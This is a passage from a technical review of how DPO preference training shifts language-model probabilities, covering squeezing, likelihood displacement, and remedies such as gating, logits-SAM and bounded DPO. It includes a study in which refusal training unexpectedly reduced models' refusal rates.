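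| 0.20 | 0.49 → 0.64 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 → 0.44 | 0.13 → 0.16 |

C loses 18% of its probability in the first row and about 2.5% in the second, but gains 22% in the third. A still gains in every row, which follows from the proof. So the remedy protects the correct answer from the negative step better than it restrains the strongest error. Raising D also takes probability from C before DPO starts. In practice, the first stage trains on the preferred response too, which should offset some of that loss.

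Ren and Sutherland tested the remedy on Qwen1.5-1.8B with Anthropic-HH. The greedy log-probability dropped when DPO began, because the rejected response had become so likely that DPO was pushing down the peak of the distribution. It later rose, but finished well below its level in the standard pipeline. The other responses also lost probability more slowly than in the standard pipeline.

They then generated answers to 1,000 test questions with each version and had GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku pick the better answer to each question. The table shows how often the remedy beat the standard pipeline after the same amount of DPO.

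| DPO epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the remedy made answers slightly worse, as expected after training on rejected responses. After DPO, it was ahead in every comparison, although a win rate of 51.5% on about 1,000 questions is indistinguishable from a tie. Ren and Sutherland excluded degenerate answers, such as endless repetition. They report that these were less common with the remedy, so the win rates may understate its benefit. A win rate measures which answer a judge prefers overall, so it can't show whether any strongest error became less likely.

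The remedy did less well in later experiments on Pythia-410M, reported in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. The preferred response's log-probability still fell by 12.2, somewhat more than under plain DPO, and the rejected response's fell only slightly less than before. These experiments used a different, smaller model and didn't repeat the win-rate comparison for the remedy, so they don't refute the original result. They do suggest that raising the rejected response's probability beforehand doesn't reliably protect the preferred response.

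### Turning down the push on unlikely responses

*Gradient-Gated DPO* adds a gate that weakens the negative gradient on unlikely rejected responses during DPO. The experiments covered Pythia-410M, Qwen-0.5B, LLaMA-7B and Qwen1.5-7B on both datasets, and mostly measured how the preferred response's log-probability changed.

Under plain DPO on Anthropic-HH, the log-probability of the preferred response fell by 11.9 for Pythia-410M, by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B and by just 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. The last two models are about the same size, so size alone does not determine how much DPO lowers this log-probability. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.1 for LLaMA-7B. With the gate, it rose in all eight combinations of model and dataset. For Pythia-410M on UltraFeedback, it fell by 7.3 under plain DPO and rose by 11.8 with the gate.

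The gate's effect is more consistent in direction than in size, so the exact sizes deserve some caution. In the paper's experiments on the gate's threshold, plain DPO lowers the preferred response by only 4.8 on Pythia-410M and Anthropic-HH, with the same number of examples and epochs.

The four-answer example leaves out one source of the improvement. DPO gives a pair less weight as its two responses separate, even if they separate only because the rejected response's probability collapses. The upward push on the preferred response then weakens as if the pair had been learned. The gate counts only part of the rejected response's fall toward the separation, so the upward push lasts longer. On Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH, the average weight shrank by 43.5% during plain DPO but by only about 25% with the gate.

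The evidence that gating produces better answers is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged answers to 30 UltraFeedback prompts, and in each of 32 comparisons the gated version won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time. The comparisons all use the same prompts, so they are far from independent. The judges also had to pick the answer closer in meaning to a reference, not the better one. Asked to describe the sea from the beach, one DPO model wrote that it was flat and then repeated "flat" more than 50 times. GPT-5.4 chose that answer over the gated model's, which was about building a 3D model of the sea.

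An earlier vision-language study used much the same idea on a far larger model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 72 billion parameters that takes images as well as text, to write captions. They multiply the rejected caption's term in the DPO loss by a "cooling weight",

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{\ell} - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

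where $\bar{\ell}$ is the rejected caption's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ sets the level below which a caption counts as too easy to reject, and $\tau$ controls how sharp the transition is. One version of the gate in *Gradient-Gated DPO* uses the same quantity without the logarithm.

Zhang and colleagues measured squeezing by training a model on 10,000 simple captioning examples from the COCO image dataset and comparing its predictions on 1,000 other examples before and after training. In the examples they display, plain DPO often pushed the top token's probability above 80%, while the cooled version kept it at 50 to 60%. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, rose from 0.12 to 0.25 under plain DPO and stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 with cooling.

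The calibration result is more direct evidence about errors than the greedy curve, because it compares confidence with correctness. Calibration would not have deteriorated if DPO had concentrated probability only on correct tokens. But the result is an average over a probe set, so it doesn't show whether the leading wrong token on any given image became more likely or the model became overconfident in general.

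The cooled version also wrote better captions, scoring 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, against 137.2 for plain DPO. In the paper's component tests, replacing the adaptive cooling weight with a constant lowered the score by only 1.1 points, while keeping the easiest rejected captions in the training data lowered it by 5.2 and removing a special SFT stage lowered it by 5.0. These results suggest that the cooling weight was not the main source of the improvement, although the paper mainly credits it.

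That SFT stage differs from the one Ren and Sutherland propose. Zhang and colleagues say it keeps rejected captions from becoming too unlikely, but their formula penalizes those captions only when they become too likely. By the softmax arithmetic, this is still fairly safe, because pushing down a likely answer does the least harm to the others.

### A correction for curvature

Another remedy keeps the same loss but computes its gradient at a different point. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. This penalises solutions where the loss rises steeply nearby. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies the method only to the final layer, which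 produces the logits. This version, logits-SAM, adds 2 to 3% to the time per step, whereas ordinary SAM nearly doubles it.

The link to squeezing becomes visible in the logits. If a plain negative gradient would change answer $i$'s logit by $\Delta_i$, their analysis implies a corrected change of

$$\Delta_i' = \Delta_i - r\, p_i \Big(\Delta_i - \sum_j p_j \Delta_j\Big)$$

to first order, where $r$ sets the strength of the correction. The bracket is positive when an answer's logit rises by more than the weighted average. For small steps, those are exactly the answers that would gain probability, so the correction holds back the gainers and helps the losers. With $r = 1$ in the four-answer example, a negative gradient on D raises A's logit by 0.49 instead of 0.60 and C's by 0.29 instead of 0.25. A then ends at 0.66 rather than 0.70, and C at 0.23 rather than 0.20.

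This weakens squeezing without removing it. Luo and colleagues prove only that, for small enough steps, the probability of the most likely remaining answer grows no faster than under ordinary gradient descent. Their measurements on real models look better than this guarantee. They tracked the probabilities of the preferred, rejected and most confident responses while training GPT-2 on a question-answering dataset and Pythia-2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts. In both cases, SAM made the preferred response more likely, slowed the decline of the rejected one and stopped the most confident one from becoming more likely.

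The gains in answer quality are modest. With GPT-5-mini as judge, Pythia-2.8B's win rate against human-preferred responses on Anthropic-HH rose from 56.4% with plain DPO to 60.5% with logits-SAM, and on the Reddit summaries from 34.8% to 36.6%. These logits-SAM figures come from the best of several settings for how far SAM moves the parameters. On the summaries, both the next smaller and the next larger setting gave a lower win rate than plain DPO. On Mistral-7B, logits-SAM raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 19.0% to 23.1%.

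Luo and colleagues also tested logits-SAM in a setting where squeezing could affect safety. They trained Gemma-2B-IT, a small instruction-following model from Google, on preference pairs about harmful requests. The starting model refused 72.3% of test prompts. Plain DPO lowered the rate to 70.8%, and DPO with logits-SAM raised it to 75.4%. All three rates match whole numbers of refusals out of 65, so if the test set had 65 prompts, plain DPO lost one refusal and logits-SAM gained two.

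## Refusal training that increased unsafe answers

Plain DPO did far more damage in an earlier, similar test than in Luo and colleagues' safety test. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse unsafe requests more often. Its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the DPO loss went down as intended.

Razin and colleagues attribute the increase in unsafe answers to likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. Other responses must then become more likely. They call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. DPO usually improves general helpfulness, so they think displacement may often be benign when training for that goal.

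### One prompt and one-word answers

Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the number of training examples, overlap between long responses, or the SFT that comes before DPO. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time, with a single token as each response. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement, such as that bad acts are sometimes necessary for important goals. After a short SFT stage on 1,000 such prompts, they ran 100 steps of DPO on one of them. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of responses and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

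| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

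When the two words in a pair were opposites, the gains went to variants of the preferred word that are separate tokens, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. Words with a different meaning gained only when the two words in the pair were near-synonyms.

These figures are the largest falls between any two training steps, not the change from the start of training to the end. The step-by-step results are milder. In OLMo-1B, training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" raised "Yes" by 0.40 on average within five steps. But by step 25 the largest increase was for "no" with a leading space, up 0.90, and after 100 steps nearly all the increases were for forms of "no".

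"Yes" also seems to have surged before "No" collapsed. Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with IPO, a related preference loss that moved the model more slowly. After 25 steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.50 and that of "No" by 0.15, so "No" can't have started much above 0.35. Its fall from 0.88 to 0.01 must have come later, and by step 100 the lower-case " no" had gained 0.94. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can therefore make it say "Yes", but in these runs the effect was temporary.

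Displacement also occurred in models that had skipped the SFT stage, though there an opposite answer gained noticeably only in Gemma-2B.

### How "No" over "Never" can favour "Yes"

The explanation lies in how training moves the prompt's feature vector, also called its hidden vector, $h$. Every token $v$ in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, $W_v$. The token's logit is the inner product $\langle W_v, h\rangle$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. DPO widens the gap between the logits of the preferred token $w$ and the rejected token $l$. The quickest way to do this by moving $h$ is to move it along $W_w - W_l$. A small move of size $\eta$ changes the logit of every token by

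$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,\langle W_v,\; W_w - W_l\rangle$$

A third token therefore gains if its vector happens to point along the difference between the other two.

In this invented example with two-dimensional vectors, the first coordinate measures how strongly a word expresses denial, and the second measures emphasis. "Never" denies more strongly than "No", so subtracting its vector leaves the direction (−1, −1), which points away from denial. The table gives the result of a step with $\eta = 0.5$.

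| Token | Vector | Logit change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 1) | −1.5 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Yes | (−1, 0) | +0.5 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

After the first step, "No" is 19 times as likely as "Never", up from 7 times, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the probability of "No" has also fallen, and the probability of "Yes" has doubled. After a second step, "Yes" is more likely than "No", at 0.67 to 0.32.

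Training also changes the token vectors, which the example leaves out. This change always pushes the preferred token up, so displacement occurs only when the movement of the hidden vector outweighs that effect.

In the real models, Razin and colleagues split the direction $W_w - W_l$ into a part parallel to the preferred token's vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for all six pairs. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the parallel part 0.16, so the update direction was almost perpendicular to the vector for "No". An update in such a direction can make unrelated or opposite tokens more likely, although these lengths don't prove that it pointed toward "Yes".

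### Displacement is not the squeezing effect

Some papers treat likelihood displacement and the squeezing effect as the same thing, and Ren and Sutherland suggested that squeezing causes the preferred response to lose probability. Razin and colleagues show that it can't do so in the setting of the squeezing proof, where the hidden vector stays fixed. There, the log-probability of a one-token preferred answer changes at a rate proportional to

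$$(1 - p_w + p_l)\,\|h\|^2$$

which is never negative. The upward push on the preferred token more than makes up for any squeezing from the rejected one. Longer responses are different, because the two pushes stop cancelling once the texts diverge, so squeezing may still contribute to displacement there.

The squeezing effect is a rise in the probability of the answer that was already most likely, while displacement is a fall in the probability of the preferred response, whichever answer gains. In the invented example, a negative gradient on "Never" alone, with $h$ fixed, would have raised "No", the most likely answer. Moving $h$ lowered "No" and raised "Yes", which started at only 0.20. The formula for the logit change has no term for how likely a token already is, so even a low-ranked answer can rise. A fall in the preferred response's probability is therefore not evidence that the model's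 strongest error has grown.

### The refusal experiment

SORRY-Bench is a collection of unsafe requests for testing whether models refuse. Razin and colleagues used 435 of its prompts, about 370 for training and 65 for testing. They sampled two responses to each prompt from the model itself, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a separate reward model picked between them.

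Both models in the experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the preference pairs compared two refusals, much like preferring "No" over "Never". One prompt asked for an email luring retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two responses were nearly identical refusals that ended with the same offer of other help, but after DPO the model wrote the email.

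On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on the test prompts were similar. Nothing in the training was meant to keep the models helpful, so this was not the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two compliant answers. Refusals fell in both cases, so pairs of two refusals were not the only cause.

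The training was also short, with about a dozen updates from one pass through 370 pairs in batches of 32. Each update was much larger than in the one-token runs, though. The experiment doesn't show whether refusals would have recovered with more training, as the "no" answers did.

### Scoring pairs by similarity

Razin and colleagues extended their analysis to whole responses and derived a score that predicts which pairs will cause displacement. They call it the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

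$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^w_k,\; \sum_k h^l_k \Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_k h^w_k\Big\|^2$$

Here $h^w_k$ is the hidden vector from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the preferred response, and $h^l_k$ is the same for the rejected response. The inner product of the two sums estimates how much lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the preferred one's. The squared length of the preferred response's sum estimates how much the upward push on that response raises its probability. A high score means the downward effect is large compared with the upward one.

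Suppose the preferred response's hidden vectors add up to (3, 1), which has a squared length of 10. If the rejected response's vectors add up to (4, 2), the inner product of the two sums is 14, so the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If the rejected response's vectors instead add up to (1, 3), the inner product is 6 and the score is 6 − 10 = −4. Training on the first pair is more likely to lower the preferred response's probability.

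The score simplifies the theory's full formula, which gives every pair of positions a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. About 69% of these coefficients were positive, so Razin and colleagues set them all to 1.

The simplified score still predicted displacement well in tests. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and in AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, then took sets of 512 pairs from five points in each ranking and ran DPO on each set. For all three models, sets with higher scores lowered the probability of the preferred responses more, and the sets with the lowest scores raised it. Two other similarity measures failed to predict displacement. One was edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, and the other compared only the last hidden vectors.

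A longer rejected response usually raises the score, because over 99% of the inner products between Llama-3-8B's hidden vectors on UltraFeedback were positive. For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues therefore divided the inner product by the product of the two response lengths, and the squared vector length by the square of the preferred response's length.

They then compared three remedies. The first added an SFT term on the preferred responses to the DPO loss. The second replaced the models' own responses with "gold" pairs, in which people had labelled both responses and a refusal from another model was preferred to a compliant answer. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs (about 18) with the lowest length-normalised scores.

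| Training | Preferred log-probability, Gemma | Preferred log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

Filtering produced more refusals than the SFT term, but it did not stop displacement. The preferred responses still became far less likely, and their probability presumably went to other refusals. The SFT term stopped displacement completely. One possible reason it produced fewer refusals is that when both of a model's responses complied, the preferred response was itself unsafe, and the SFT term made it more likely.

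The filter also discards almost all of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% of them worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Most of the discarded pairs contain two refusals or two compliant answers, because pairs with one of each tend to have low scores. A developer with reliable refusal labels might get much of the benefit by keeping only the mixed pairs, without using hidden vectors.

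### Whether compliance was already the leading alternative

Any answer other than a refusal counts as an error in this experiment, so the strongest error on every prompt was some non-refusing answer, both before and after training. It is harder to tell how likely such answers were before training.

Llama's initial refusal rate was 74.4%, and it seems to have refused nearly every time on most prompts. When two responses were sampled for each prompt, both were refusals on more than 70% of prompts. That share would have been about 55% if Llama had refused every prompt at the same rate, and at most 74.4% if it had always refused some prompts and never refused the others. The comparison is rough because Razin and colleagues sampled the pairs at a temperature of 1 and measured refusal rates at 0.7. If it holds, much of the new compliance must have come from prompts where Llama had rarely complied.

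Compliance, an unlikely kind of answer before training, therefore replaced refusal, the most likely kind. For kinds of answer, this is the opposite of squeezing. What happened to the strongest error on any given prompt is unknown, because Razin and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred responses, not those of particular compliant ones. The compliant text that was most probable before training may have gained the most, or a different one may have overtaken it. The one-token results leave a similar gap, because they list tokens by how much probability they gained and don't give their initial probabilities.

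### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, blame the loss function. DPO and similar methods only reward a larger margin between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, without constraining which way either one moves.

Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability, meaning the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected response. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so to first order

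$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that combines the step size, $\beta$ and the pair's weight in the loss. The inner product appears in both lines, which is why Yuan and colleagues call the effect gradient entanglement. The table gives invented values for the possible outcomes, in units of $C$.

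| $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ | $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The margin grows in every row. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, which makes both responses less likely when the inner product of the two gradients is large. But in one of their runs on summaries of Reddit posts, both responses became more likely. When the rejected response is the model's strongest error, DPO can therefore make that error more likely instead of suppressing it.

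This account overlaps with that of Razin and colleagues. The preferred response becomes less likely when $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_w\|^2$ is positive, and the CHES score has the same form, with sums of hidden vectors in place of gradients. Computing the score takes only one pass of the model over the data, with no gradients. The gradient account also covers cases where the rejected response becomes more likely, but it doesn't identify which other responses become more likely, as the analysis of token vectors does for single tokens.

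The two groups disagree more about the remedy. Razin and colleagues recommend choosing pairs whose responses differ more, and their gold pairs show that ordinary DPO can work on such data. Yuan and colleagues propose changing the algorithm, either by normalising the two gradients or by applying the loss to only some of the tokens. They suggest the second option because two responses can have strongly aligned gradients overall even when the gradients of individual tokens are opposed or barely aligned.

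### Losses that protect the preferred response

Other remedies keep the pairs and change the loss. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) compare three of them in *Rethinking DPO*. They start by observing that the DPO loss can approach its minimum if the rejected response's probability goes to zero, even if the preferred response's probability never rises.

DPO-Positive, or DPOP, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. In the notation used earlier, where $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the two responses' probabilities relative to the reference, the loss is

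$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\rho_w}{\rho_l} - \lambda \max(0,\, -\beta \log \rho_w)\Big)$$

The penalty is zero at the start of training and whenever the preferred response's probability is above its starting value, so in those cases DPOP behaves exactly like DPO. The penalty discourages the probability from falling below that value but adds no incentive to raise it further.

Razin and colleagues tested DPO with a likelihood (SFT) term, which adds $\alpha$ times the SFT loss on the preferred response. The total upward push on that response is $\beta$ times the pair's weight, plus $\alpha$. With common settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the DPO part contributes 0.05 at the start and less as the pair separates, so at least 95% of the push comes from SFT. That can help, because in the four-answer example SFT on the correct answer weakened the strongest error more than the pair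 C over D did. But the model can also drift far from the reference and overfit. The right value of $\alpha$ is also hard to guess. Of the three values Razin and colleagues tried for each model, the best was 1 for Gemma and 0.1 for Llama.

Bounded DPO, which Cho and colleagues propose, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$$

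The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference probability, which limits how much the loss can fall when the rejected response's probability collapses. Suppose training lowers the preferred response's probability from 0.40 to 0.20 and the rejected response's from 0.10 to 0.001. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ordinary DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.517, even though the preferred response is now half as likely. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture is 0.0505 and the bounded loss ends very slightly higher than it started.

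Cho and colleagues prove that when a model trains on a single pair and the loss never rises, the preferred response keeps at least $(1-\lambda)$ times its starting probability. At $\lambda = 0.5$, its log-probability can fall by at most 0.69, whereas it fell by 48 for Llama in the refusal experiment. The guarantee doesn't cover other prompts or answers, so the model's strongest error can still survive if it is outside the pair.

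Bounded DPO also weakens the negative gradient, by half at the start when $\lambda = 0.5$. With that setting, one step on the pair C over D in the four-answer example leaves the strongest error at 0.38 rather than 0.42, and the correct answer at 0.51 rather than 0.48. A rejected response that was already rare still gets half the usual negative gradient at first, whereas Mouiche and Bahi's gate removes almost all of it.

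Cho and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. Under plain DPO, the preferred and rejected responses both became less likely, so responses outside the pairs became more likely. DPOP, bounded DPO and DPO with an added likelihood term all made the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The version with the likelihood term pushed these probabilities almost to 100% and 0%, far from the reference model, while DPOP and bounded DPO stayed close to it. However, in a separate toy problem with four possible responses per prompt, DPOP and plain DPO both failed to suppress some of the responses outside the pair.

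They also trained models on full datasets and tested them on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

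Bounded DPO scored highest in every column, but it beat the next best method by less than a point, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. DPOP and the likelihood term each scored below plain DPO in one column, so protecting the preferred response doesn't reliably improve a model's answers. Neither benchmark measures refusals, where displacement did the most damage.

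## Wrong rankings that preference training leaves in place

Even when training protects the preferred response and its probability rises throughout, that response can still end up less likely than the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often this happens. They study errors in which the starting model makes the rejected response more likely than the preferred one.

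Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Guessing would score 50%. Reward accuracy, a more lenient measure, requires only that the preferred response's probability has risen relative to the rejected one's since training began.

### Ranking accuracy before and after tuning

Chen and colleagues tested four preference-trained open chat models: Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Tulu 2 7B DPO and Zephyr 7B DPO. Their ranking accuracy was below 60% on most datasets. The main exception was a synthetic dataset on which three of the four scored about 95%, but several models without preference training scored above 90% on it too.

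The versions of Tulu and Zephyr from just before DPO are also public, so we can see the effect of DPO on them. The table gives ranking accuracy on HH-RLHF (another name for Anthropic-HH) and AlpacaFarm. "Whole" compares the probabilities of complete responses, and "per token" compares their average log-probabilities per token.

| Model | HH-RLHF, whole | HH-RLHF, per token | AlpacaFarm, whole | AlpacaFarm, per token |
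|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr before DPO | 46.2% | 49.5% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Zephyr after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 42.1% | 54.3% |
| Tulu 2 before DPO | 46.7% | 51.8% | 41.9% | 53.2% |
| Tulu 2 after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% | 42.1% | 53.4% |

No figure moved by more than 1.4 points. But these models were trained with DPO on other data, so the table mostly shows that DPO on one dataset doesn't correct wrong rankings on another.

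To test this directly, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, three times each with different random seeds, and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had flipped when validation loss reached its lowest point, where a developer would normally stop. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after, when the model was already overfitting. They report the same pattern for the other two models and for all the seeds, but the 10% figure comes from that single run.

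The table suggests that a little over half the pairs start in the wrong order. Correcting a tenth of those would raise ranking accuracy by about five percentage points at most, and some other pairs flipped from right to wrong.

### How low the loss must go

The DPO loss compares the model with the reference model, so it contains the reference's mistake. Write $c$ for the size of that mistake and $m$ for the current model's preference, leaving the prompt out of the notation:

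$$c = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}, \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}$$

A positive $c$ means the reference favours the rejected response $y_l$, and a positive $m$ means the model in training favours the preferred response $y_w$. Rearranging the DPO loss gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(m + c)\big)$$

At the start $m = -c$, which gives the usual starting loss of 0.693 on every pair. The loss falls steadily as $m$ rises. The ranking becomes right when $m$ reaches zero, and at that moment the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The ranking is therefore right if and only if

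$$L_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

which is the main theorem in the paper.

The gradient on a pair also shrinks as the pair approaches the flip. The slope of the loss with respect to $m$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta(m+c))$, and its size falls from $0.5\beta$ at the start of training to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta c)$ when the ranking flips. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$.

| $c$ | Rejected response is more likely by a factor of | Loss needed for the right ranking | Gradient weight at the flip, relative to the start |
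|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.644 | 95% |
| 4.15 | 63 | 0.507 | 80% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.313 | 54% |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.0067 | 1.3% |

The second row is the Volvo question, with "BMW" as the rejected answer. When training had moved "Volvo" to 0.10 and "BMW" to 0.60, the loss was 0.58. It would have to fall to 0.507 for the two answers to be equal.

Log-probabilities add up over a response, so a gap of 50 can come from small differences at each token. If both responses are 100 tokens long, the rejected one is more likely by a factor of only about 1.65 per token on average, yet DPO will hardly ever flip the ranking of such a pair.

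The shrinking weight makes large gaps disproportionately slow to close. If a given weight always moves $m$ by the same amount, the training needed to close a gap of $c$ is proportional to $\beta c + e^{\beta c} - 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this is 2.7 for a gap of 10 and 152 for a gap of 50, so a gap five times as large takes 56 times as much training.

The usual training metrics can improve while the ranking stays wrong. Suppose training narrows the gap from 50 to 30. The loss on the pair falls from 0.693 to 0.127, and the reward margin, $\beta(m+c)$, rises from 0 to 2. The pair counts as correct for reward accuracy, yet the rejected response is still about ten trillion times as likely as the preferred one. Training can also lower the average loss through pairs that started in the right order, without correcting any wrong rankings. Chen and colleagues found that most of the growth in the reward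 margin came from such pairs, and that most pairs the trained model ranked correctly were ones the reference model had already ranked correctly.

A smaller $\beta$ makes a wrong ranking easier to flip. With $\beta = 0.01$, flipping a gap of 50 only requires the loss to fall to 0.474, and the gradient weight at that point is still 76% of its starting value. But $\beta$ also keeps the model near the reference, so lowering it allows more drift everywhere else.

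IPO, a related preference loss, has a stricter limit. It trains the model until the gap has improved by exactly $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a setting similar to $\beta$. With $\tau = 0.1$, that is an improvement of 5. A pair that starts with a gap of 10 in favor of the rejected response therefore ends with a gap of 5, which leaves the rejected response about 150 times as likely as the preferred one. The loss is then zero, so more training on the pair would not help.

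### What perfect training would achieve

DPO has no such ceiling when everyone agrees that the preferred response is better. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer $y_w$, a model that minimised the DPO loss perfectly would satisfy

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If three out of four raters prefer $y_w$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, which is enough to reverse any log-probability gap up to about 11 nats. If all raters prefer $y_w$, the factor is infinite.

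Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate an ideal ranking accuracy on AlpacaFarm, which has several votes per pair. They tried five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. Measured per token, the median ideal accuracy was 97% or 98% for three of the models and 73% for Gemma, while the actual accuracies were 53% to 54%.

The paper's ideal figures for whole responses are harder to accept. It treats a unanimous vote as a 99.9% preference, so at $\beta = 10$ the ideal model only doubles the odds of the preferred response. That can't raise Zephyr's accuracy much above the 42% it had before DPO, unless most of the wrongly ranked pairs had log-probability gaps below 0.7. Yet the lowest ideal accuracy reported for Zephyr is 90%. The per-token comparison is safer, and it still shows training falling far short of what the loss allows.

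### Pairs that moved the wrong way

The theorem gives the loss at which a ranking flips, but it doesn't predict whether training will reach that loss, and a shrinking gradient is not the only obstacle. Chen and colleagues give three HH-RLHF pairs that were especially hard for Pythia 2.8B. In the hardest, a user says they will check a VPN service on a review site. The preferred reply is well over a hundred words of further advice, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The gap for this pair is 457.6.

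At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the loss on this pair averaged 3.05 over three seeds, up from 0.693 at the start of training. The rejected reply had therefore gained probability relative to the preferred one. The same happened with the other two pairs, whose losses ended at 2.2 and 0.95.

A pair's gradient weight equals $1 - e^{-L}$, where $L$ is its loss. At a loss of 3.05, the weight is about 0.95, nearly twice its starting value, so DPO was correcting this pair more strongly than at the start and still failing to fix the ranking. Training on other pairs is the likely cause. DPO often makes both preferred and rejected responses less likely, and a small drop in log-probability per token adds up to a much larger total drop for a long reply than for a two-word one.

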